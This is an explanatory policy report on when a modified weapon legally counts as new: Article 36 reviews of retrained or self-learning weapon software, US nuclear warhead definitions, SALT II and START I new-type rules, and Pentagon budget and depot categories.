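Most states have a treaty duty to check whether they could lawfully use a new weapon, but the treaty does not say how much an old weapon must change before it counts as new. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that also advises governments on the law of war, recommends a review whenever a modification alters what an existing weapon does. The Pentagon's rule for weapons with autonomous functions is broader and sets no minimum size for the change. Software makes these rules harder to apply because it can change a weapon's behaviour several times a year while the hardware stays the same.

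### What Article 36 requires

The duty to review new weapons comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. According to the text in the ICRC's casebook, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

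These verbs cover even weapons that are new only to the state concerned. A country that buys a missile another army has used for thirty years is acquiring it, so the buyer has to carry out its own review, even if the seller already did one.

Article 36 does not mention modifying a weapon, so a state that wanted to avoid a review could argue that an upgraded missile is still the old missile. The counterargument is that engineers who give a missile a new ability are developing something, whatever it is called. OpenAI's ban on weapons "development" raises the same difficulty. Unlike that policy, Article 36 also covers a new *method* of warfare, meaning a new way of using a weapon. An armed force's lawyers therefore have good reason to review a plan to use an old missile against a new kind of target, even if engineers have not changed the missile.

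An ICRC factsheet describes a review in two steps. Lawyers first look for a specific prohibition, such as the ban on biological weapons. If they find none, they ask whether the weapon, in its normal or expected use, would comply with the general rules for all weapons. Those rules forbid, among others, weapons that strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. An upgrade that doesn't change a missile's warhead will seldom affect the first step, so most of the legal review will concern the second.

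Article 36 leaves each state to decide who carries out the review. The ICRC has collected good practice from governments, summarised in The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*. Reviews should start as early as possible and involve several professions, and military lawyers should have technical training in the systems they examine. According to the ICRC's undated page *Review of new weapons*, only a few countries are known to have a formal review procedure. Article 36 does not oblige a state to publish its findings, so a manufacturer's suppliers may never learn whether a review took place.

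### Which states have to do it

Article 36 binds only states that have joined the Protocol. Russia, China, Britain, France and Australia have joined, but the United States, India, Israel, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey have not. Those states might still have to review weapons if the rule has become customary international law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they sign. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) examines whether it has, as well as who must conduct reviews, what they must review and when.

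The United States has reviewed its weapons as a matter of national policy since 1974, before the Protocol existed. A policy is easier to change than a treaty because a defence secretary can rewrite it without another government's agreement. But the general rules on weapons don't depend on the review, so an American commander who used an indiscriminate weapon would break the law of war whether or not a lawyer had examined it.

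### Which modifications count

The best-known answer is in the ICRC's 2006 guide, Lawand's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*. The guide is non-binding advice, though the ICRC says government experts from ten countries commented on it. It calls for a review of an existing weapon if a modification alters the weapon's function. It also calls for a new review when a state modifies a weapon that has already passed one, but does not repeat the condition that the modification must alter the weapon's function.

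Read literally, the guide therefore sets a stricter rule for weapons that lawyers have already examined. That makes sense because the earlier review described a particular weapon, and someone has to check whether the description still fits. For most small changes, the check could be brief.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of the "intended acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The example missile is semi-autonomous, so its manufacturer can avoid senior review by keeping the operator in charge of target selection, but it cannot avoid legal review that way. The word "substantially" limits when an approved autonomous weapon must return to senior officials, and the rule on legal review has no equivalent limit.

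The US Army and Air Force have their own regulations on legal review, which also cover modified weapons. Britain and Australia, both parties to the Protocol, review modifications as well as new purchases. In all three countries, a weapon's age or name alone doesn't determine whether it needs a review.

The table compares four rules. The last is a draft from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which had no legal force.

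| Rule | Weapons covered | What leads to review | Minimum change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | All | A "new" weapon, means or method | Not defined |
| ICRC guide | All | A modification that alters function, or any later change to a reviewed weapon | Altered function, in the first case only |
| Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous | A "modification" | None |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Existing autonomous weapons | Further development or modification | "Significant impact" on targeting functions or expected effects |

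Of the five missile jobs, software that chooses targets is the clearest case for review, because the lawyers who approved the missile relied on a person to distinguish a tank from a school bus. The identical processor is the weakest case, because it alters no function. The Pentagon's rule still covers it if swapping the chip counts as a modification, and a lawyer would want test results showing that the missile behaves as before.

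The misfire repair restores the function that the lawyers approved, but if it changes when the missile can fire, they might need to review the missile again. Under the guide's first test, a manufacturer could argue that longer range and better accuracy don't alter the missile's function, because it still does the same kind of thing. That argument would not help under the guide's second test if the missile had already passed a review.

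### Updates and retrained models

An ordinary software update leaves a record that a lawyer can use, because engineers know which lines they changed and can usually say what each change should do. Someone needs to reconsider whether the weapon is lawful if the update changes how it recognises a target, but not if it only corrects the spelling on a maintenance screen.

A *retrained model* is harder to assess. Retraining a machine-learning program on new examples changes the numbers, often millions of them, that determine its output, but the surrounding code may stay the same. A lawyer would learn almost nothing about what the weapon will now attack by comparing the old and new numbers, and so has to rely on tests.

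The choice of test also matters, because a model can improve overall while getting worse in the respect that matters legally. In an invented example, engineers test a recognition program on images of 900 military vehicles and 100 civilian lorries.

| Result | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles recognised | 810 of 900 | 873 of 900 |
| Civilian lorries mistaken for military vehicles | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
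| Correct answers overall | 90.8 per cent | 96.8 per cent |

The retrained model mistakes more than twice as many civilian lorries for military vehicles as before, even though an engineer could truthfully call it more accurate. A lawyer who saw only the bottom row would miss the increase. The change might still be lawful, for instance if an operator checks every target, but the earlier review no longer describes the weapon accurately.

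It makes little sense to exempt retraining from a new review just because engineers only added data. Under a useful rule, the need for a review would depend on whether the new version makes different mistakes, especially about people and civilian objects, and whether the earlier review relied on the old error rates.

A weapon's surroundings can also change while its model stays the same. Software that distinguishes tanks from tractors in summer may do worse in snow. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires programmes to monitor changes in a weapon's design and operating environment, and to identify when they call for more testing. That rule concerns tests, but poor results could give lawyers a reason to reopen a review even if the weapon has not been updated.

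### Weapons that learn in service

Most machine-learning models stop learning before they are tested and released. A weapon could instead keep adjusting its model in the field, for example after each encounter with a new decoy. Its behaviour would then differ from what the lawyers reviewed, even though no engineer had released a new version.

A legal review of one version of a weapon that keeps learning can't cover every version it might become. Lawyers could instead approve limits on what the weapon may learn. For example, they might let it adjust how it filters radar noise but forbid it to add a class of target or search a wider area. This only works if engineers can show that the limits hold, which is much easier for a limit on where the weapon searches than for one on what it treats as a military vehicle.

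The ICRC (2026) argues in a March position paper that existing law already prohibits weapons that cannot be reliably directed at specific military objectives, and that this matters particularly for opaque systems. If testing can't establish what a learning weapon will attack, the weapon may fail its review, and further reviews of the same kind would not help.

The safest arrangement is a weapon that does not learn in the field. It records data in service, engineers retrain the model on the ground, and testers examine the result before release. Every change is then an ordinary update with a date and a version number. This process is slower, so an enemy's new decoy may work for weeks, whereas a weapon that learned in the field might adapt sooner.

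### Is continuous review workable?

Several specialists want legal review to continue throughout a weapon's life rather than be a single decision. Damian Copeland and Lauren Sanders, who work on Australian military law, favour reviewing autonomous weapons in stages, from design into service. Copeland would concentrate on functions that the law of war regulates, such as telling a soldier from a civilian. A change to one of those functions would then matter more than a larger change to the engine. Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi want lawyers to work with engineers while the algorithm is still being designed. They would also extend review to software that shapes military decisions but is not itself a weapon.

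Other proposals put more weight on evidence. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, has stressed that reviewing autonomous functions depends heavily on testing, which is expensive and requires technical expertise. Netta Goussac, a lawyer who has worked on weapons reviews, has drawn attention to predictability, because a reviewer must be able to foresee what a weapon will do to judge whether its use would be lawful.

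One objection to continuous review is that it would overwhelm the lawyers. An armed force with 20 software-controlled weapons, each updated every two weeks, would need 520 reviews a year. If each took a month, the force would have to stop updating its weapons or stop reviewing them properly. Delay can also endanger civilians, because some updates correct dangerous mistakes, such as a missile that misclassifies ambulances as troop carriers. An army that discovers such a mistake should not have to wait months for permission to install the fix.

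The objection holds against a full review of every update, but hardly anyone needs one. At the first review, lawyers could list the facts their approval depends on, such as the permitted targets, the operator's role and the highest acceptable rate of certain mistakes. Engineers would check each update against the list and return to the lawyers only if one of those facts had changed. Computers could do part of the checking. Directive 3000.09 already requires testers to use automated tools "whenever feasible" to check that software changes have not damaged critical safety features.

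The Pentagon has a particular reason to make such a system work, because under its own directive, engineers should be able to reprogram autonomous weapons quickly. That ability would be of little use if every change needed a full legal review.

With a checklist, the engineers who decide whether to consult the lawyers are often the people who want to release the update on time. An independent tester would reduce this conflict of interest by deciding which cases go to the lawyers. Small changes can also accumulate, so engineers would have to compare each release with the version the lawyers last reviewed, as in senior review.

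### What the UN talks say about modification

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary devices. A group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement in a working document, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Under the version of 18 December 2025, states "should" review any further development or modification of an existing autonomous weapon if the change has a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets or on its anticipated effects.

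This clause is closer to a usable test than the word "new" in Article 36 because it specifies which changes matter. A retrained recognition program would qualify if it noticeably changed what the weapon attacks, and a larger warhead might qualify because it changes the weapon's effects. A new battery ordinarily would not. But the clause applied only to weapons that were already autonomous, so the example missile, once it received its target-selection software, would instead have come under a neighbouring clause on legal reviews during study, development, acquisition or adoption.

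In their draft, the experts also asked states to ensure that a weapon could not significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would have allowed a weapon to learn to see through smoke, but not to significantly extend its own search area without human intervention.

In March, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called in *Box IV* (2026) for this part of the text to become legally binding. In August, the ICRC (2026) urged the experts in a working paper to keep all the elements in their draft report and add a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people directly.

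The group adopted its report on 4 September, after further changes. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the adopted text no longer referred to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A lawyer reviewing a retrained model needs it to be at least predictable and reliable. The deletions did not alter Article 36, so states bound by it still have to review new weapons during development.

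The report's definition of an autonomous weapon could bring more upgrades under review. It describes weapons and technological components "operating together" that are *capable* of identifying, selecting and engaging a target without intervention by the operator. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the looser wording could include parts of a network that might contribute to an attack. If so, a distant sensor or an analysis program might need review under Article 36, though he finds it unclear whether states intended this.

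On that reading, the report would come close to CSIS's proposal to treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system. The word "capable" would also cover a missile with dormant target-selection software, which the Pentagon can treat as semi-autonomous if it intends to use the missile only that way. Sari's reading is plausible but contested, since the group's chair said the new wording meant essentially the same as the old.

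In a statement recorded in a UN transcript, Turkey said that the report's references to control and human judgement create no legal standards beyond existing law, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so neither Article 36 nor the report would give it a treaty duty to review an upgrade.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the treaty's review conference in November. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts have two years to do this and to recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026). The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to a call for negotiations that 163 states had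 supported at the UN General Assembly's First Committee in October. Because the conference works by consensus, a single government can still block a binding rule on modifications.

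## Can better range or accuracy amount to a new weapon?

Better range or accuracy can amount to a new weapon if the test is what the weapon can destroy. Against a hardened target such as a missile silo, halving a warhead's miss distance has the same effect as making its explosion eight times as powerful. But the American laws and Cold War treaties that separate new nuclear weapons from modified ones define them by components, written requirements and physical dimensions, which outsiders can check more easily than accuracy, and their definitions do not mention accuracy. Governments have argued about this distinction for longer over nuclear weapons than over any other kind, and much of the argument is public.

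### What Congress has counted as a new warhead

In 1993 Congress passed the Spratt-Furse amendment, which made it US policy not to conduct research "which could lead to the production" of a new low-yield nuclear weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New Nuclear Warheads*. *Yield* is the energy that a nuclear explosion releases. Congress defined a low yield as less than 5 kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

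Congress made an exception for research needed to modify an existing weapon to address concerns about its safety or reliability. The exception depended on the reason for the work. Engineers can truthfully cite reliability as the reason for replacing almost any ageing part, even if the replacement also performs better, as Raytheon found with the circuit cards in its AMRAAM missile.

The limit itself concerned only explosive power. The amendment mentioned a "precision low-yield warhead" as an example, so its sponsors evidently worried about small warheads accurate enough to be useful. Yet the ban covered any new 4-kiloton warhead, even an inaccurate one, but not a very accurate 6-kiloton one.

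President George W. Bush's administration asked Congress to repeal the ban in 2003. Kucia's *Administration Seeks Repeal of Ban on Nuclear Weapon Research* reports the Pentagon's complaint that the law had "negatively affected" efforts to counter weapons of mass destruction. The American Institute of Physics quoted an opponent of repeal who argued in the Senate that no nation had developed lower-yield weapons while the ban was in effect. This claim is hard to verify because states keep such research secret, and the ban applied only to the United States.

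Congress repealed the amendment in November 2003, but engineers still needed its specific authorisation to begin full development of a low-yield weapon. In 2018, Congress authorised the energy secretary to "modify or develop" such a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. Because the wording covered both, nobody had to decide whether the warhead, which engineers made by modifying an existing one, was new. The same law relaxed the requirement for other low-yield weapons, and a note in the U.S. Code now requires only that the energy secretary specifically request the money.

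A broader rule covers warheads of any yield. Congress adopted it in December 2002 and has kept its definitions of "new" and "modified" nuclear weapons ever since. The definitions were in section 2529 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*) until December 2025, when Congress moved them unchanged to Title 10, section 6120 (*Requirements for specific request for new or modified nuclear weapons*).

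Both definitions depend on the *pit*, which is the core of a warhead's first stage, and the *canned subassembly*, which is the sealed unit that forms its second stage.

- A **new** nuclear weapon contains a pit or canned subassembly that was neither in the American stockpile nor in production on 2 December 2002.
- A **modified** nuclear weapon contains a pit or canned subassembly that was in the stockpile on that date and that engineers are changing to meet a different military requirement from those that applied when the weapon first entered the stockpile.

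Neither label prohibits work on a weapon. If the energy secretary wants to take a new or modified weapon beyond the feasibility study, the department must request the money in a separate budget line and Congress must authorise it. Until 2022, the rule also covered earlier research that could lead to production. Congress has since changed the rule, in two steps, to apply later in the process, and asks only to be told about the earlier work.

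The 2002 law also had exceptions for life extension and for changes made "solely to address safety or reliability concerns". It defined life extension as work that lets a weapon keep meeting its original military requirements. Congress deleted both exceptions and the definition in 2009. Even without the exceptions, a repair that serves only the original requirements does not produce a "modified" weapon. But a warhead with a newly designed pit now counts as new even if its designers' only aim was safety.

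These definitions exclude some large improvements for two reasons. First, on a literal reading, a nuclear weapon is "modified" only if engineers change the pit or the canned subassembly itself. A better fuze, casing or guidance system doesn't count, even if the armed forces ordered it to meet a new requirement. Second, the armed forces write the requirements. If they originally asked for a bomb that could destroy bunkers, engineers who double its accuracy are helping it meet the old requirement better.

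If a similar rule treated the explosive warhead as the example missile's defining component, the manufacturer could do all five jobs without producing a new or modified weapon. None of the jobs, including the software that chooses targets, would change the warhead.

### How much accuracy is worth

Analysts of nuclear war commonly compare weapons for use against hardened targets with a simple measure:

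K = Y^(2/3) ÷ D²

Y is the yield, and D is the distance from the target within which half of the warheads would land. The distance at which an explosion can still crush a given target grows with the cube root of the yield, so the area it can crush grows with the yield to the power of 2/3. Dividing by D² compares that area with the area over which the warheads scatter.

Halving D makes K four times as large. Raising the yield instead would take an explosion eight times as large, because Y^(2/3) has to quadruple. The table gives other cases.

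| Change | K rises by a factor of | Yield increase with the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yield doubled | 1.6 | 2 times |
| Miss distance cut by 10 per cent | 1.2 | 1.4 times |
| Miss distance halved | 4 | 8 times |
| Miss distance cut from 10 metres to 3 | 11 | 37 times |

The last row uses the example missile's numbers. They are only a rough guide to a conventional weapon, which may destroy its target by hitting it directly, but they show why an engineer might choose better guidance over a larger warhead.

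K is not a probability, and greater accuracy eventually brings little further benefit. Suppose a warhead has an even chance of destroying a silo. If its aim is centred on the silo and its misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, halving the typical miss distance raises the chance to about 94 per cent. Halving it again adds only another 6 percentage points. K is also of little use for targets that are soft or spread out, such as a city or an army camp, where a few metres hardly matter.

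Range does not appear in the formula because it determines which targets a weapon can reach, not what the weapon does to them. A missile that flies 15 per cent farther can reach about 32 per cent more area from the same launch point. It is a new threat to the people who live in the added area, but its effect on everyone else is unchanged.

### The B61 bomb's new casing and new tail

American aircraft have carried the B61 nuclear bomb since the 1960s. The government has given each of the bomb's many versions its own number but has treated them all as modifications of one weapon.

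The B61-11, which entered service in 1997, fit that description only loosely. Engineers took the nuclear parts of an older version, the B61-7, and put them in a strengthened casing so that the bomb could bury itself before exploding. An explosion just below the surface damages a deep bunker far more than the same explosion in the air. Officials called the bomb a modification because its nuclear design was unchanged. They also said it replaced the B53, a much more powerful bomb from the early 1960s with fewer safety features.

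Critics replied that no earlier B61 could attack deep bunkers in this way. Both sides had the facts right, but one compared the bomb with the whole American arsenal, which could already threaten bunkers with the B53, and the other compared it with earlier B61s, which were much less able to do so. The Spratt-Furse ban, then in force, did not apply because the bomb's yield was far above 5 kilotons. The 2002 definitions would not have covered the change either, because it was to the casing.

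With the B61-12, the dispute moved to accuracy. This version replaces several older B61s, which had no guidance, and has a tail kit that steers it as it falls. Unofficial estimates put its maximum yield at about 50 kilotons, compared with about 360 for the B61-7, one of the bombs it replaces. By the formula, the B61-12 is as effective against a hardened target as the B61-7 if its miss distance is slightly more than half as large. Outside analysts believe the tail kit makes the miss distance smaller than that, which would make the B61-12 more effective against such targets.

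American officials used the same trade to argue for the bomb. They said the military requirements had not changed, and that better accuracy let engineers meet them with a smaller explosion, which would cause less fallout and kill fewer people nearby. One version could also replace several, leaving fewer bombs to maintain. *Nuclear Modernization, Enhanced Military Capabilities, and Strategic Stability* (Kristensen, 2016) quoted Admiral Cecil Haney, then head of US Strategic Command: "We seek no new military capabilities in our nuclear forces." President Barack Obama had made a similar promise.

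The official case is strong if the baseline is the whole B61 family, because older versions could already destroy most of the same targets, though with a larger explosion. It is much weaker if the baseline is the B61-4, whose nuclear parts the B61-12 reuses. The two have about the same maximum yield, so the B61-12 is more accurate without being less powerful.

James Cartwright, a retired general and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in 2015 that the bomb's lower yield and reduced fallout could make some president see it as more usable. If he is right, the smaller explosion that officials cited as a humanitarian benefit also changes when the weapon might be used, even if its targets stay the same.

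### A fuze that makes up for a miss

The W76 warhead has been on American submarines since 1978. The government extended its life with a version called the W76-1, whose changes included a new fuze, the device that controls when the warhead explodes. In *Warhead "Super-Fuze" Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force*, Kristensen (2017) accused the Navy of greatly increasing the warhead's capability "under the cover of an otherwise legitimate life-extension".

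The fuze adjusts the height of the explosion to make up for part of the error in the warhead's path, so some warheads that would have missed a silo by too much can now destroy it. Yield and miss distance stay the same, and so does K. A rule based on the textbook formula would therefore not have covered this upgrade.

*How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) estimates that the new fuze roughly triples the overall killing power of existing American ballistic missiles. By the formula, engineers would have had to make the warheads about five times as powerful to gain as much from explosive power alone. Kristensen and colleagues also calculated that all American submarine warheads could now destroy hardened targets, compared with about 20 per cent a decade earlier. These are outside estimates because the government keeps the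 warhead's performance secret.

The government's defence is that the W76-1 was a life extension. The warhead was ageing and its fuze was among the parts due for replacement. The submarine fleet could already destroy silos with the W88, a more powerful warhead carried by some of its missiles. The Navy had not entirely hidden its plans either. In 1997 Rear Admiral George Nanos, who directed its strategic missile programmes, wrote in a professional journal that with a modified fuze the older warhead could meet the Trident II missile's original requirement against hardened targets.

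Nanos's article contains evidence for both sides. It shows that the Navy knew what a new fuze could do and wanted the result, which is evidence against the improvement being a side effect of replacing old parts. It also shows that the requirement predated the life extension. However, the requirement was for the Trident II, which entered service in 1990, twelve years after the warhead. The statutory definition refers to the requirements that applied when the *weapon* first entered the stockpile, so the new fuze arguably served a different one. The W76-1 still avoids the "modified" label because a fuze is neither a pit nor a canned subassembly.

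An adversary has little reason to care about that distinction. The Russian International Affairs Council's *U.S. Nuclear Warheads' Scary Modernization* discussed the fuze as a threat to Russian silos that would free many American warheads to attack other targets. The article relied on the American analysts' report, so it does not confirm their numbers. But Kristensen and colleagues were worried about this reaction, arguing that other nuclear states would increasingly see the submarines as first-strike weapons and plan for the worst.

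### The five per cent rule in SALT II

American and Soviet negotiators found this line harder to draw because neither side could inspect the other's designs. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II, let each country modernise its intercontinental missiles but flight-test and deploy only one new type, so the two governments had to agree how much a missile could change before it counted as new.

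They compared each missile with the ones that had flown by 1 May 1979. It was a new type if it differed from them in any of these respects:

- the number of stages
- the type of propellant, liquid or solid, in any stage
- the length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, by more than 5 per cent

*Throw-weight* is roughly the combined weight of a missile's warheads, the equipment that releases and aims them, and any decoys. Both increases and reductions of more than 5 per cent counted, although the negotiators allowed a country to make a missile lighter by giving it fewer warheads or decoys. They also forbade either side to put more warheads on an existing type of missile than it had already tested.

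The fixed date prevented either country from repeatedly enlarging a missile by 4 per cent, because each new version had to stay close to the 1979 original. The treaty allowed some room for experiment with the one new type each country could build. The new missile's dimensions became the baseline after its twenty-fifth test launch, or after the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, and later missiles of that type had to stay within 5 per cent of them.

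Accuracy is not on the list, so either country could put better guidance in an old missile and halve its miss distance without creating a new type. The negotiators probably had little choice, since a foreign observer may see where a test warhead lands but not where its owner aimed it. They picked features that satellites and radars could help measure, although several of these are poor indicators of what a missile can destroy.

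Range is not on the list either, but SALT II used it elsewhere to sort weapons into categories. The treaty put special limits on air-launched cruise missiles that could fly more than 600 kilometres. Once one had flown that far in a test, every missile of its type counted as long-range. A 15 per cent improvement would have had no legal effect on a 500-kilometre missile, which would then reach 575 kilometres, but it would have taken a 550-kilometre missile past 600 kilometres and made it subject to the limits. Export controls on missiles also use a fixed range.

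### Was the SS-25 an old missile?

The Soviet Union began testing a missile called the SS-24 in 1982 and notified the United States that it was the one permitted new type. In early 1983 it began testing another, the SS-25. The Soviet Union said the SS-25 was a modernised version of the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s, and so did not count as a new type. The United States called it a second new type and a violation.

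According to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 per cent greater than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted difference. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile's throw-weight and overestimated the new one's. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords* reported that the Soviet news agency Tass dismissed the American charges as "mythical" and "imaginary".

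Akhromeyev's explanation could have been true. If the true difference was 5 per cent, the American result would follow from underestimating the old missile by about 18 per cent and overestimating the new one by about 18 per cent. Those are large errors for an intelligence service that tracked Soviet test flights, but much smaller than one might expect from the 50 per cent difference in the headlines.

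The treaty did not supply the baseline data that could have settled the matter. Its main text, published as the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, required an agreed database of how many weapons each side had, but not of their weights and dimensions. Both sides had agreed to limit increases to 5 per cent, but the Soviet government refused to disclose its missiles' specifications, so only it knew the baseline for that limit.

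Compliance with SALT II was hard to verify. American analysts relied on watching test flights and intercepting telemetry, the data that a missile radios to the ground about its performance. The treaty allowed a country to encode telemetry unless this impeded verification, and American officials conceded that deciding whether it did was a "judgment call". The Soviet Union sharply increased its encoding around 1981. US officials told the Washington Post that the encoding was most extensive on the SS-25, so Moscow was withholding evidence that could have proved its claim about that missile.

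A joint commission was supposed to deal with such disputes but could only discuss them. The Americans raised the SS-25 there for years without result. Reagan's *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, of March 1987, listed the missile among four Soviet violations of SALT II. Reagan said the general pattern of Soviet noncompliance was the main reason he had decided in May 1986 to stop observing the treaty, which the Senate had never ratified.

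Some people in Washington thought the accusations unfair. The Press' *Arms experts fault report* (1985) reported that one American official called a similar 1985 report a "political document" that did not give a balanced picture, though the official was criticizing the report as a whole. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* called the definition of a new type imprecise and reported that some analysts thought the SS-25 might fit through a loophole.

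The 5 per cent threshold was not the main cause of the failure. If the American estimate was right, the SS-25 would also have broken a limit of 10 or 20 per cent. A looser limit would have helped only if the difference had been small enough for a measurement error to decide the answer. A separate weakness was that the criteria for a new type left out mobility, which gave the SS-25 much of its value. Soviet crews could move it by road, so it was harder to destroy than a missile in a silo. A protocol to the treaty had banned mobile launchers, but only temporarily.

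The Carter administration had first proposed banning all new types, but the Soviets refused. Ralph Earle, who had led the American negotiating team, later called the restriction on new types only "a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington had wanted. By then the United States was also developing a second new missile, the Midgetman. This was legal as long as the missile was not flight-tested or deployed, because the restriction did not cover design.

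### What START I changed

The two countries signed the next major treaty, START I, in 1991. It set looser limits for most dimensions and made them far easier to apply.

| Feature | Change that made a new type under SALT II | Change that made a new type under START I |
|---|---|---|
| Stages or propellant type | Any | Any |
| Launch-weight | More than 5 per cent | 10 per cent or more |
| Length | More than 5 per cent | 10 per cent or more, for the missile without its front section or for the first stage |
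| Diameter | More than 5 per cent | 5 per cent or more, for the first stage |
| Throw-weight | More than 5 per cent | An increase of 21 per cent or more, together with a change of at least 5 per cent in the length of the first stage |

Under START I, extra throw-weight alone no longer made a missile new. The first stage also had to change in length, which inspectors could measure. The two governments exchanged technical data on their missiles, allowed on-site inspections and, with limited exceptions, stopped encoding telemetry from test flights. They also listed every existing type by name, with the SS-25 separate from the SS-13, so the new treaty could work without settling the old argument.

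The Soviet Union declared a throw-weight of 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 for the SS-25, about two-thirds more. START I had its own rules for measuring throw-weight, so these figures do not strictly prove a violation of SALT II. But they fit the American account much better than the Soviet one, and Moscow could have provided them in 1983.

START I's definition of a new type still did not include accuracy. If the START I or SALT II criteria applied to the example missile, the manufacturer could cut its miss distance from 10 metres to 3 without creating a new type, provided the improved guidance did not noticeably change the missile's size or weight. Whether the extra range created a new type would depend on how the engineers achieved it. A longer motor might exceed the limits, but software that flies the same missile more efficiently, as happened with the AMRAAM, would not.

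## How do budget and export rules separate upkeep from improvement?

Under most American budget and export rules, work stops being upkeep when it makes a weapon perform better than a recorded standard. The rules differ over which standard counts, how large the improvement must be and who decides. They also serve different purposes, such as protecting government workshops, preserving Congress's control of spending, keeping soldiers safe or limiting the spread of missiles. An official can therefore correctly call the same job maintenance for one purpose and an upgrade for another.

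### Work reserved for government depots

The armed forces own large workshops, such as the B-52 depot in Oklahoma, and Congress wants to keep them operating. The U.S. Code's *Limitations on the performance of depot-level maintenance of materiel* bars a military department from spending more than half of its yearly depot-maintenance money on contractors. To apply that cap, officials have to know what counts as maintenance.

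Section 2460 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Definition of depot-level maintenance and repair*, covers work that requires "the overhaul, upgrading, or rebuilding of parts", so a modest upgrade can count as maintenance. It excludes the purchase of "major modifications or upgrades" meant to make a weapon perform better. A change must therefore be both large and intended to improve performance to fall outside the definition. The section gives no figure for how large a "major" change must be.

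Installing parts for a safety modification counts as depot maintenance, but buying them does not. Congress's definition also covers any software maintenance that the Pentagon classified as depot-level as of 1 July 1995, before much of the code in today's weapons was written.

The U.S. Code (2011) briefly broadened the definition of depot maintenance to include "adaptive modifications or upgrades" and changes to operational software. In January 2013, Congress restored the older wording and backdated it to the end of 2011.

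A military service that wants to give more work to contractors has a reason to call the work a major upgrade, because the cap on contractor work then doesn't apply. A manufacturer dealing with an AI company's ban on weapons development has a reason to call its work upkeep instead. So a depot official's acceptance of a label is weak evidence to anyone else of how the work should be classified.

Congress guarded against a similar trick in the next section of the same title, which covers the transfer of civilian employees' work to contractors. The Pentagon may not reorganise, divide or otherwise change a function to escape the required competition. A function that is modernised or upgraded but "still essentially provides the same service" isn't a new requirement. The definition of depot maintenance has no comparable sentence.

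### Which account pays for a change

Congress gives the Pentagon money for particular purposes. *Procurement* money buys capital assets, such as F-35 fighters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *Operation and maintenance* money pays for running costs, and *research* money pays for development and testing. The main rule for dividing improvements among the three accounts, in the Department of Defense's *Financial Management Regulation Volume 2A, Chapter 1* (2008), depends on the performance envelope.

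| Work on a weapon already in production or service | Account that pays |
|---|---|
| Redesign that increases the current performance envelope | Research |
| Work to extend its useful life within the envelope, while the weapon is still in production | Procurement |
| Work to extend its useful life within the envelope, after production has ended | Operation and maintenance |
| Life extension of either kind that needs developmental tests, or operational tests by an independent agency | Research |
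| Purchase and installation of a fully developed and tested modification kit | Procurement |

The envelope rule applies to any improvement, however small. A redesign requires research money whether it makes a missile fly 1 per cent or 15 per cent farther. A manager therefore gains nothing by splitting a large improvement into small ones, even though the baseline is the *current* envelope, which moves each time the Pentagon accepts an improvement. SALT II allowed changes of up to 5 per cent, so its negotiators needed to measure them from a fixed date to stop small changes from adding up.

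When officials are unsure which account should fund a change, they must use research money. They are also supposed to consult DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, before deciding that a change stays within the weapon's existing performance envelope and needs no testing.

Because asking for an independent test moves a change from the maintenance account to the research account, a manager with plenty of maintenance money but little research money has a reason to decide that no test is needed. Consulting DOT&E reduces that temptation if the manager does so early and describes the change honestly. A manager could also define the envelope broadly at the start, so that later improvements fall inside it.

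Of the five missile jobs, longer range and better accuracy clearly require research money. Software that chooses targets almost certainly does too, because it would need development and extensive testing even if the envelope covers only physical performance. Money for the identical processor and the misfire repair would normally come from the other two accounts. But the F-35's move to new computers shows how much testing a like-for-like replacement can need. If the processor requires an independent operational test, research money pays for it as well.

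So research funding is a poor sign of a materially new capability. The Pentagon also uses research money to make aircraft engines already in service more reliable, easier to maintain and safer, even when the work doesn't make the aircraft fly faster or farther.

The chapter dates from October 2008. The Department of Defense lists only two later memoranda for it, one on a cost threshold and one on the proceeds of arms sales, so the envelope rule appears unchanged.

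### When a modification is a "new start"

Congress also wants to know about the Pentagon's *new starts*, which are programmes, projects or modifications that Congress has not previously funded. Because modifications count, an upgrade to a bomber built in 1961 can be a new start.

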